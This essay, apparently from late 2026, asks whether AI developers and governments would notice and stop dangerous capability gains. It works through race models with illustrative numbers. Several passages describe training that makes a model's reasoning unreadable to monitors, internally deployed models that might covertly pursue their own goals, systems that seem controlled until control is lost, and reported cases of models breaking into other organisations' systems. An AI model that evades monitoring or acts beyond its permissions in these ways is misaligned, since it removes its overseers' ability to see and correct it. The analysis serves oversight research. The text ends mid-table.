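# Would institutions notice and permit dangerous AI development?

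## What would it mean to notice and permit a dangerous gain?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes a slightly more demanding definition from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which describes systems "generally smarter than humans". While pursuing AGI, a developer (a company that trains the most capable models) may produce a model with a new ability that makes large-scale misuse or loss of human control more likely, or discover a training method that yields such a model. Either would be a dangerous gain. The question is whether the researchers, companies and governments concerned would recognise it and, if they did, whether they would let the work continue. A pessimistic answer is that they would let it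 continue, because the rewards of AGI and the fear of losing it to a rival outweigh caution at every level. Whether that is right depends partly on the meanings of "notice" and "permit", which people use loosely.

In a hypothetical case, a team at a developer changes how it trains its next model. The new version finishes in an afternoon the research tasks that took its predecessor a week. It also writes only a few clipped lines of working before it answers, instead of pages, and the staff who read those lines can no longer tell why it did what it did.

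That working is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can compute only so much in one step, so on a hard problem it writes an intermediate result on a scratchpad, reads it back in and carries on. Developers adopted the scratchpad because it made models more capable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, it was a lucky accident that people could also read it for signs of trouble. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that this works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model actually does, and that training can make it less accurate.

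The company's training team may not see a danger, because the score it was trying to improve has gone up and the shorter transcripts look like an efficiency gain. The safety staff run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. These would probably detect the jump in research skill, but they would detect the missing reasoning steps only if somebody had thought to test for them. Some developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Laws can set these thresholds too. But unreadable reasoning isn't an ability, so a policy organised around abilities may not cover it. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the conditions for passing a first industry-wide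 threshold should centre on how well people can monitor a model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers have yet to agree on a shared standard.

The engineer can decline to adopt the change, the head of research can overrule the engineer, and the chief executive or the board can overrule both. A government could also block it if it has the legal power and someone has told it about the change.

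Something close to this case occurred in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a method that had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra while making less of its reasoning visible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the method, "recurrent depth", reduces the computing needed for each prompt but takes part of the reasoning out of natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had limited the method's use to keep the reasoning legible. People inside OpenAI therefore knew about the change and had considered its effect on monitoring, but people outside learned of it from an anonymous source in the press shortly before the model's release.

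### Four ways of going ahead

A developer might go ahead with a dangerous gain without knowing about it. Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It tracks progress by how accurately a model predicts text, and matches levels of accuracy to the abilities that appeared at them. It was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. According to the summary of the post in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more abilities to appear soon, and OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

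In a less clear case, somebody at the company knows about the dangerous gain but the company, in any useful sense, doesn't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report alarm among staff at two leading developers. For the purposes of a decision, a company has noticed when a finding reaches the person who can stop a training run, not when an engineer expresses worry in a chat channel.

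A developer may also have the warning in hand but doubt it, thinking it wrong or too weak to act on. The Astra dispute is an example. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning how much thinking it can do before it has to write something down, was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Pachocki may well be right, and if so, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning, as Hashim notes. Doubt is a failure only when the danger is real, and at the time of the decision nobody can use the outcome to tell sound doubts from convenient ones.

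Alternatively, the developer believes the warning but accepts the risk because the benefits look big enough. Everybody does this to some degree. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no one can bring the risks to zero but that good choices can make them very small. A person who accepts a very small risk for the sake of new medicines has permitted that risk without obviously doing wrong. Accepting a risk becomes a problem when it is large or when the people who would bear it had no say.

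Finally, a developer may approve the work because it thinks a more careless rival will make the same gain anyway. It agrees that the gain is dangerous and might even prefer that nobody had it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley illustrated this reasoning with rough numbers, supposing that things go right 80% of the time if your company moves quickly and 60% of the time if somebody else does. On those figures, stopping alone would raise the chance of things going badly from 20% to 40%, so a developer can accept the 20% risk and sincerely believe that it has made the world safer.

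The weak point is that the figures are the developer's own estimates of its competence and its rivals' carelessness. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI, for example, says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers hold to comparable standards. If two rivals each assign 80% to themselves and 60% to the other, both will go ahead, even though at least one of them is mistaken.

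In practice, these states of mind are mixed. In his essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons. The first, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, is a claim that not building would be worse. The second, that the benefits are great, is a reason to accept some risk knowingly. The third, that he believes AI can be built safely, is a judgement that the evidence of danger falls short. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe differently, a promise that depends on Anthropic noticing the danger.

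In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that safe building was impossible. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. That question is a good way to tell the motives for going ahead apart, because someone who does so only because of rivals should welcome a pause that binds everyone, while someone who has accepted the risk for the benefits should still object.

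These cases need different remedies. Better evaluations help a developer that doesn't know about a dangerous gain, and may persuade one that doubts it. They do very little about a developer that has read the results and decided to carry on. If that developer is worried about rivals, a binding agreement could change its decision without any new evidence about the model.

### Training, internal use and release

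"The company stopped" is ambiguous because it could mean that the company stopped training a model, using it internally, or releasing it to the public. Training and internal use can both continue without a public release.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. Stix and colleagues argue that the most capable systems will be used internally first, and that some may never be released. Developers have a strong motive to use them heavily, because AI researchers are the scarcest labour at an AI company, and a model that can do their job helps build the next model. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could unknowingly give this work to a system that covertly pursues its own goals.

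In the invented case, the new model's strength is research, so it is most useful to the company that made it. If the developer only cancels the public release, outsiders cannot misuse the model unless they steal it. But the model would still be working on its successor, with access to the company's computers and with reasoning that nobody can follow. Withholding release therefore greatly reduces the risk of misuse but does little to prevent loss of control. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly been arguing over this issue, with some asking whether to keep future models for internal use only and others whether to keep training them at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI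 Reportedly Warn*.

Halting training is the earliest stop and prevents the most, since a model that doesn't exist can't escape or be stolen. It is also the hardest to justify to colleagues, because the developer has to act on a forecast of what the model could have done.

A developer can also hold a model back to repair it. Anwar and colleagues took three test models whose written reasoning no longer matched their behaviour and trained them further to restore the link. This recovered most or all of the monitoring ability that had been lost. The developer in the invented example could try the same before using the model for anything, and lose some time instead of the whole gain. Whether the method would work on a much more capable model is an open question.

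### A chain of checks

Stopping a dangerous gain depends on up to four steps: whether the developer notices it, whether the developer then holds back, whether outsiders such as a government or the press learn of it in time if the developer goes on (knowingly or not), and whether those outsiders then act and the work stops. Outsiders can learn of a problem months later, which is a long time in this industry. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test four months earlier.

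The numbers that follow are invented. Nobody has measured any of them, and they serve only to show how the steps combine.

Say the developer notices with probability 0.8 and, having noticed, holds back with probability 0.5. Out of 100 dangerous gains it notices 80 and stops 40. That leaves 60 still going, 20 of them unnoticed and 40 known to the developer. Outsiders learn of half of those 60 and act on 0.4 of what they learn, which stops another 12. So 48 go ahead, a probability of 0.48. As a formula:

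share that goes ahead = (1 − notice × hold back) × (1 − learn × act)

= (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

If outsiders are equally likely to learn of noticed and unnoticed gains, about 32 of the 48 are cases in which the developer knew. With these inputs, permission is a bigger problem than ignorance. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Share that goes ahead |
|---|---|
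| None | 0.48 |
| Developer always notices (0.8 to 1.0) | 0.40 |
| Developer holds back more often (0.5 to 0.8) | 0.29 |
| Outsiders always learn in time (0.5 to 1.0) | 0.36 |
| Outsiders act more often (0.4 to 0.8) | 0.36 |

Perfect noticing helps surprisingly little, because the developer still goes ahead with half of the gains it notices. The comparison slightly favors holding back, which rose by 0.3, while noticing could rise by only 0.2. Raising noticing by 0.1 prevents 4 gains in 100, and raising holding back by 0.1 prevents about 6. For a developer that was good at holding back but bad at noticing, raising noticing would prevent more. Whatever the inputs, the two multiply, so raising either one helps little while the other is near zero.

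The main assumption is that the steps are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. For one thing, outsiders get much of their information from the developer. Suppose they learn of three quarters of the gains the developer knows about and none of the others. They still learn of 30 out of 60, and 48 still go ahead, but those 48 now include every gain the developer missed. If the developer noticed every gain, the total would then fall to 35 instead of 40, because outsiders would also learn of more gains.

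Shared pressure creates a worse dependence. Whatever makes a company reluctant to stop, such as a close rival, may make its government reluctant too. Suppose that half the time pressure is low, and the developer holds back with probability 0.8 and outsiders act with probability 0.7. The other half of the time pressure is high, and those probabilities drop to 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, as before, and the overall share that goes ahead rises only from 48 to about 52 in 100, but under high pressure it is about 80 in 100. Stix and colleagues recommend stacking safeguards like slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another, but shared pressure makes the safeguards more likely to fail together.

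The calculation also assumes that each gain is either permitted or stopped once, for good. In practice, stopping a gain may only delay it, and a second developer may reach the same gain a few months later. The risk also grows with the number of gains. If each of five dangerous gains has a 0.48 chance of going ahead, and we again assume independence, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 96%.

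This is a practical matter in December 2026. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's list of incidents. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September and that Anthropic has put off training its next one until at least January. Yet Anthropic kept releasing updates to its top models through the autumn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and OpenAI still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in *People must remain in control of the future*.

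## Why might the pull of AGI defeat oversight?

The pull of AGI is the money, power, knowledge and security that its builders hope to gain, together with the fear that a rival will gain them first. The argument that this pull would overcome caution is older than OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, collected opinions on whether political and business leaders would handle the technology well. His own answer was "probably not". He warned that the quotations in *Elites and AI* (2013) were only ones he had happened to find, and that they weren't strong evidence of anything. But several of the pessimists gave reasons that people still give, and later writers have added more. None of them sets out the whole case in one place. Assembled, it has five premises:

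1. The prize is unusually large. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, wrote that superhuman AI would give a country "control of everything", including the power to shut down its rivals' AI projects.
2. Every builder fears a rival and thinks itself the safer pair of hands. Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries agreeing to go slowly. If China keeps the agreement, the United States can win by hurrying, and if China breaks it, the United States feels it has to hurry too.
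3. Evidence of danger is ambiguous, and the people who judge it gain from carrying on. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected AI to become more capable while control over it also appeared to improve. Eventually some system would throw off its restraints, and a last-minute scramble to slow down would probably come too late.
4. People who would refuse to do the work leave or never join. When a worried investor or researcher stays away, someone less worried fills the place.
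5. Officials face the same incentives as companies. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that a government watching a rival approach AGI would want to obtain it or destroy it.

If all five hold, everyone who could stop a dangerous gain has a reason to let it through.

Muehlhauser's collection also includes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, but it proves little. Asked what political or competitive system would make many squabbling AIs safer than one carefully built AI, he answered "None". A reader objected that this is about competition between AIs, not directly about how leaders would behave. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, is more specific. In Washington they often meet policymakers who think the companies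 have their AIs under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem. They also cite Google's chief executive, who called the risk of human extinction "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk rose. These are anecdotes from two campaigners, but they describe how everyone could go ahead in good conscience, each expecting somebody else to step in.

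### A bet on the end of the world

Miller illustrates this in his book *Singularity Rising* with a bettor considering a horse called Recursive Darkness, who pays well but seems unlikely to win. Miller gives no odds, so suppose she has one chance in ten and a winning $100 bet returns $600. On average the bet returns $60, so the bettor should keep the $100. Then the bettor reads in the small print that the world ends if Recursive Darkness loses. In that case the bettor dies with or without the $100. If she wins, the bettor has $600 after betting and only $100 otherwise. Money is useful only if she wins, so the bettor puts everything on her.

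Investors may also have reason to fund a dangerous AGI company, according to James Miller. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he described a company that can't raise money because its chance of success is too low. It switches to a plan that is just as likely to succeed, but whose failure would produce an AI that destroys humanity. The company can then truthfully tell investors that no other stock is likely to do better, because in any world where other stocks still pay out, its own plan has worked. Miller's *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) had applied this reasoning to share prices, which reflect only the worlds in which money keeps its value. A high share price therefore doesn't show that investors think the company is safe.

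Muehlhauser objected that investors, unlike people betting on a race, can change the outcome by refusing to fund the company. Miller answered with a story about a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilisation. The miner tells you that if you don't invest, someone who doesn't believe in the monster will, and that if this mine stays shut, somebody else will eventually dig. You would bear the risk either way, the miner argues, so you may as well share the profit. On this view, a selfish investor ignores the total probability of catastrophe and considers only how much their own money adds to it, which for most investors is close to nothing.

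Miller's reasoning describes a small shareholder well. It describes much less well someone who runs one of the leading developers, of which Aguirre counts only a handful, or a president who could halt several of them, because their choices change the total risk. It therefore explains why investors keep supplying money better than it explains why the people in charge would spend it on something they thought might kill them.

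Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepted Miller's logic in a printed reply but called the assumptions extreme. Miller had imagined one firm building the whole system at once and remaking the world overnight, whereas Hanson expects many firms to each improve a small part. Miller conceded to Muehlhauser that past technologies support Hanson on this, and that his own analysis is worthless to anyone who considers a sudden takeoff unlikely enough. Hanson added that 83.2% of private firms have a controlling shareholder as manager, and that such an owner would probably consider scenarios in which money becomes worthless, even if stock prices don't reflect them.

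Hanson had hoped to see a market failure under milder conditions, and *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) offers one. In its model, firms give resources to AI agents that may divert them to other ends, and the more the agents divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits everyone becomes. Investors price their exposure to that loss but take its probability as given. The failure doesn't require sudden change or a single firm that builds everything. The result is theoretical, but it supports the useful part of Miller's argument, that each investor can behave sensibly while all of them together make a disaster more likely.

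### Does a large prize make racing worthwhile?

Valuable technologies do not always get built. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Countries barely pursue human cloning, though as far as Grace knows they never explicitly agreed to avoid it. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

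Her examples show that large benefits do not force anyone to pursue them. But no country that gave up cloning feared that a neighbour's clones would take it over. Miller's prize combines a benefit with a threat, so nuclear weapons are a closer comparison than vaccines.

The prize may not justify the risk for humanity as a whole. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year. With a realistic degree of risk aversion and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If the risk continues and grows with consumption, the planner never accepts it. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. The 0.28% threshold depends on contestable choices about how to value the future.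 Still, it is hard to argue that people who share the surveyed researchers' estimate and keep building AGI are acting for everyone's benefit, unless they believe that someone worse would otherwise build it.

Grace tests that excuse with three simple games. Two players each hold ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In what she calls a suicide race, any building destroys everything. Between them is a game in which building by either player, or both, brings a 50% chance of destruction. Your payoffs are:

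| Who builds | Arms race | 50% chance of destruction | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −6 | −11 |

In the arms race, you should build no matter what your rival does. If destruction is certain, you should not build even if your rival does, because building only adds its cost to your losses. If the chance of destruction is 50%, you should do what your rival does, since holding back is better if they hold back (0 beats −1) and building is better if they build (−6 beats −10). On these payoffs, the arms race persists while the chance of destruction is below 45%, copying your rival is best between 45% and 90%, and not building is best above 90%.

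Grace's payoffs, which she says she made up, make defeat by a rival exactly as bad as extinction. Suppose instead that extinction means losing 100 units and defeat still means losing 10. If your rival holds back, building is then worthwhile only when the chance of destruction is below about 8%. But if your rival is building, joining in is worthwhile up to a 90% chance, as before. This is because your rival has already put everyone in danger and, in this game, your joining adds no further danger, which puts you in the position of Miller's bettor.

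But a small increase in risk can reverse that result. If your rival alone creates a 50% chance of destruction and your joining raises it above 54%, you do better to stay out. The dispute over racing is therefore largely about how much danger one more racer adds, and there are good reasons to think it adds some, since rivals hurry each other and skip precautions.

Staying out of the race also frees a player to work on safety, which can be more useful. In another of Grace's models, players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half the benefit of your safety work passes to your rival. In one case, your best choice is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, even though AI is fairly safe, with a 7% chance of doom if nobody aligns it, and your rival is racing flat out and is more likely than you to misuse a victory. Getting your rival halfway to full safety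 is worth more than the victory you gave up. Other plausible settings give other answers, and Grace claims only that the case for racing isn't obvious.

That companies are racing doesn't settle this either. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities hauling in wooden horses, each trying to get one before its enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do it is a poor reason to copy them. In a 2023 *Time* article, she described a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he trusts his own footwork more than someone else's.

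Aguirre accepts more of this than his pessimism suggests. He thinks a race can end in only four ways: someone stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks that while one participant is committed to racing, the others feel unable to stop, but that they can escape if the participants come to see that they are in a suicide race, as he says the United States and the Soviet Union did late in the Cold War. He and Grace largely agree about the incentives of someone who understands the danger, but Grace is more hopeful that the people involved can come to understand it.

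### Warning signs and the people who read them

Muehlhauser's *Will AGI surprise the world?* quotes Yudkowsky's long-held prediction that the public would see no difference between the latest AI breakthrough and earlier stunts such as IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. People who already worried about AI would keep worrying, and everyone else would fit the news into their existing opinions. Muehlhauser disagreed. He thought policymakers would respond once prestigious AI scientists said publicly that the technology was plausibly only a few decades away, much as they had responded to ozone-depleting chemicals and global warming. He was still pessimistic about the result, because he expected leaders to know what was coming but fail to coordinate.

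Muehlhauser was closer to the truth about attention. Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, and nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But someone who believes that AI in general is dangerous could still fail to recognise a particular dangerous gain, and might dismiss a new model's odd results as a bug in the test. The premise about ambiguous evidence still holds in this narrower form.

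Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Muehlhauser quotes among the optimists, thought ordinary business incentives would help, because an AI that its owner can't control is a bad product. He argued that while control is unsatisfactory, the incentive to improve it is about as strong as the incentive to make systems more capable, and stronger if control is very poor. He also expected people to get practice, because each difficult control problem would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes.

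This works best for failures that annoy customers. If an AI agent wastes its employer's computing power, the employer loses income and wants a remedy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* examines how far that lost income can discipline firms. When the agent harms another firm, its owner may not bear the full cost. A model can also become harder to supervise without becoming a worse product. The hypothetical research model with unreadable reasoning would be worth more to its developer than its predecessor, whose reasoning was readable. Christiano's incentive would start to work only after something had visibly gone wrong, but Wei Dai worried about systems that appear to be under control until control is lost.

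The people judging the warning signs may also be unrepresentative. Miller's miner gets his funding from people who don't believe in the monster, and a company could likewise hire people who don't believe in the danger. Suppose ten teams are able to build a dangerous system, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is only about 11%, so at least one team would probably go ahead even though most are cautious.

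Grace replies that refusals needn't be independent. Even without a treaty or central authority, people avoid many things because the people around them do, or because others would think badly of them. If a shared norm or law governed all ten teams, the chance that they all refuse could be close to 80% again. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant heads of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence. She also notes that many people from the AI safety community have gone to work at AI companies, and some run them. So worried people do join, though it is harder to say whether they change anything once there.

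### Officials and an attentive public

Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, argued that governments have an incentive to work together to prevent a runaway AI, because nobody would profit if it killed everyone. By contrast, somebody would have profited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and taken over the world. She was right that nobody would profit from a runaway AI, but governments act on what they expect, and each may expect to get an obedient one.

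Governments do differ from Miller's investors in two ways that support Salamon's view. An investor can only withhold its own contribution, while a government can bind every company on its territory at once, which removes the domestic competition that each company cites as its reason to continue. A government also stands to lose its own power. Aguirre points out that if humanity loses control of AI, the American government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China. The racing argument remains strong mainly between countries, because no authority can bind both sides. Thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that America needs to win the AI race, but that going "pedal to the metal" without guardrails is the wrong way to do it.

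In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett disputed a different part of the pessimists' case. He argued that many stories about AI disaster assume an "inattentive humanity". In one such story, an AI tries to escape its data centre, and the public forgets the attempt as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Barnett thought events had already made this implausible. While AI was still fairly harmless, President Biden had signed an executive order on it, Britain had held a summit on AI safety, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had warned of extinction. He attributed this mostly to impressive new models, and little of it to campaigning. He expected regulation to tighten as systems grew more capable, because people think ahead, take expert advice and care about not dying.

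Barnett had a good case against Yudkowsky's prediction that nobody would change their mind, but he gave weaker evidence that attention to AI risk would last. Aguirre notes that the US government has since rescinded the executive order, one of Barnett's main examples. Barnett also worried that governments would pass badly designed rules, so he wasn't predicting that attention would be enough.

His objection also doesn't address a large part of the pessimistic case. The rival governments in Miller's scenario may fully understand the danger and want an agreement, and the leaders in Muehlhauser's know that AGI is coming. Neither scenario depends on people failing to pay attention, so showing that they are paying attention doesn't refute a claim about what they will do next.

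### The argument for hope

Before collecting opinions, Muehlhauser had written out the best optimistic argument he knew. He credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details. In this argument, visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, because progress in fields such as vision and speech has mostly been smooth and benchmarks make it easy to follow. Leaders will probably respond to the signals, as they did to the risk of asteroid impacts, and self-interest will push them harder than it does on climate change because they would be among the victims. Their response will probably suffice, because they can find good expert advice by simple rules of thumb, early AI systems can help make later ones safe, and countries can overcome arms races.

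Muehlhauser wasn't comforted, because he thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that there was a more than 10% chance of AI arriving without visible signals, and that any safety measures leaders took would probably fall short.

Some of these doubts are more serious than others. If there is a 90% chance of visible signals, the highest his estimate allows, a 70% chance that leaders respond, and a 70% chance that their response suffices, the chance of all three is about 44%. The two 70% figures are invented. Making the signals certain raises the total only to 49%, while making the response certain raises it to 63%. Some signals have also appeared since he wrote, including the break-ins by AI models that four developers disclosed in 2026. A particular dangerous gain could still go unnoticed, but the optimists' claim that there would be public warnings has held up well,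 while their other two claims remain unproven.

### What carries the conclusion

The pessimistic argument can still hold if some of its premises are false. Even if cautious staff stayed at their companies, managers could overrule them. A developer attracted by the prize needs only one reason to go ahead despite the danger, whether that is doubt about the danger, competition from a rival or a willingness to gamble, so removing one reason leaves the others.

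The claim about officials matters more, because even if every developer would go ahead, a government with power over the leading ones could stop them, and two or three governments acting together could stop nearly all of them. For the pull of AGI to defeat oversight, these governments must also decline to act or act too late. Miller's reasoning about small contributions gives this premise the least support, since a government's decision makes an obvious difference. The remaining reason for governments to hold back is fear of other countries.

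It is easier to defend the claim that anyone is unlikely to stop a dangerous gain under present incentives than the claim that nobody could. Incentives make some choices more likely than others, but to show that stopping is impossible, a pessimist would have to show that every leader and official gives in every time. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 already count against the claim that developers never pause for safety, though a delay is not a permanent halt. An optimist can accept that stopping is unlikely under present incentives and work to change them.

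All of this can happen even if the actors believe in the danger. Miller thought rival nations might go "full throttle" even if they understood that haste could destroy the world. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in a model of the AGI race, where competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. The region disappears in the model if firms face large enough private liability for the harm they cause, so even this outcome depends on rules that people could change.

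However, someone who thinks that winning means near-certain death has no selfish reason to race, as Grace's suicide race shows. People can knowingly race only if they believe that the odds are tolerable, or that a rival will build the same thing anyway and joining adds little danger. Both beliefs are convenient for people who want to build AGI, and neither is easy to check. So a racer who accepts the danger may still partly doubt the evidence, and may doubt the evidence about what a rival would do more than the evidence about what the model would do.

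### What each side should expect to see

Much of the available evidence fits both views. Pessimists and optimists alike can expect worried speeches, public statements and short pauses after embarrassing incidents. Other events would help to tell them apart:

| Event | If the pull of AGI is winning | If oversight is working |
|---|---|---|
| A developer finds a serious danger | It explains the finding away, or resumes on schedule without a remedy | It stays stopped until it has solved the problem |
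| A rival refuses to pause | The developer soon resumes | The developer holds back and loses ground |
| A rival offers a joint halt | The developer or government finds reasons to decline | It accepts and helps work out how to check compliance |
| Cautious staff object | They leave and the work carries on | Their objections change the decision |
| The public becomes alarmed | Governments pass weak rules, or repeal them | Governments gain the power to halt a model, and use it |

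The best way to judge a pause as evidence is by how much the developer loses from it. A pause that a developer needed anyway, to fix security or wait for new chips, is very weak evidence, but Miller would struggle to explain a pause during which a competitor took the developer's customers. Likewise, one company pressing on after a doubtful warning is weak evidence for the pessimists. It would be strong evidence if several companies and their governments pressed on after a warning that they all publicly accepted.

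The pessimists' predictions also differ on what happens next. Yudkowsky predicted early on that officials would remain confused about AGI until the end. Muehlhauser predicted that they would understand it fairly well and hold meetings about it, but fail to agree on strong enough measures.

In 2023, Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. If Congress passes such rules and an agency uses them to stop a model that its developer wanted to keep, that will be strong evidence against the premise about officials.

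## What do race models and exercises predict?

Grace's games were about whether a player should build something dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a short mathematical model, which researchers still build on, to study how careful the builders will be if all of them go ahead. The competitors in the model all judge the danger correctly, so they know what risk they are accepting.

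### How much safety can the leader afford?

In one race model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning every precaution. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

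A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

In the next case, two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by D and chooses safety level s. Capability and safety use the same scale, so the laggard can make up a lead of 0.2 by choosing a safety level 0.2 below the leader's. Armstrong and colleagues give the result without the intermediate steps, which are short.

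1. If the laggard accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard then gets 1 − e. Accepting defeat is worth s × (1 − e).
2. To win, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI then works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − D.
3. The laggard accepts defeat as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − D. Rearranging gives s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most D/e, or full safety if D is larger than e. If it were more careful, the laggard would do better by overtaking. If it were less careful, it would be adding risk to a race it was already winning. With a lead of 0.2:

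| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

To check the middle row, suppose the leader chose safety 0.6. The laggard could win with safety just below 0.4. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to the laggard, while accepting defeat would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the leader lowers its safety to 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, and the laggard gains nothing by overtaking.

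With e = 0.5, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If both had taken every precaution, the leader would still have won, and they would have received 1 and 0.5. But the leader can't count on the laggard to take every precaution, because the laggard could cut its safety to just under 0.8 and expect 0.8 instead of 0.5. So two teams that understand the danger, agree about it and would both prefer a careful race still cause a disaster more often than not. A rule that stopped the laggard from cutting its safety would help them, but better evaluations wouldn't.

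The model leaves out some reasons for hope. It assumes that no team can refuse to race and that precautions always slow a team down. The second assumption excludes Christiano's point that an AI its owner can't control is a bad product. If some safety work also makes an AI more useful, teams will do that work anyway, and the formula applies only to the remaining precautions.

There is some evidence that people behave like the laggard in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development, where Unsafe was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice. Their appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. The setting was artificial, but the experiment recorded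 what people actually chose, whereas the model only calculates what a perfectly rational player would choose.

### More rivals and more information

With more than two teams, the size of the lead is a matter of luck. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ = 2, the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by twice as much as any team could gain by abandoning all precautions. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

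| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
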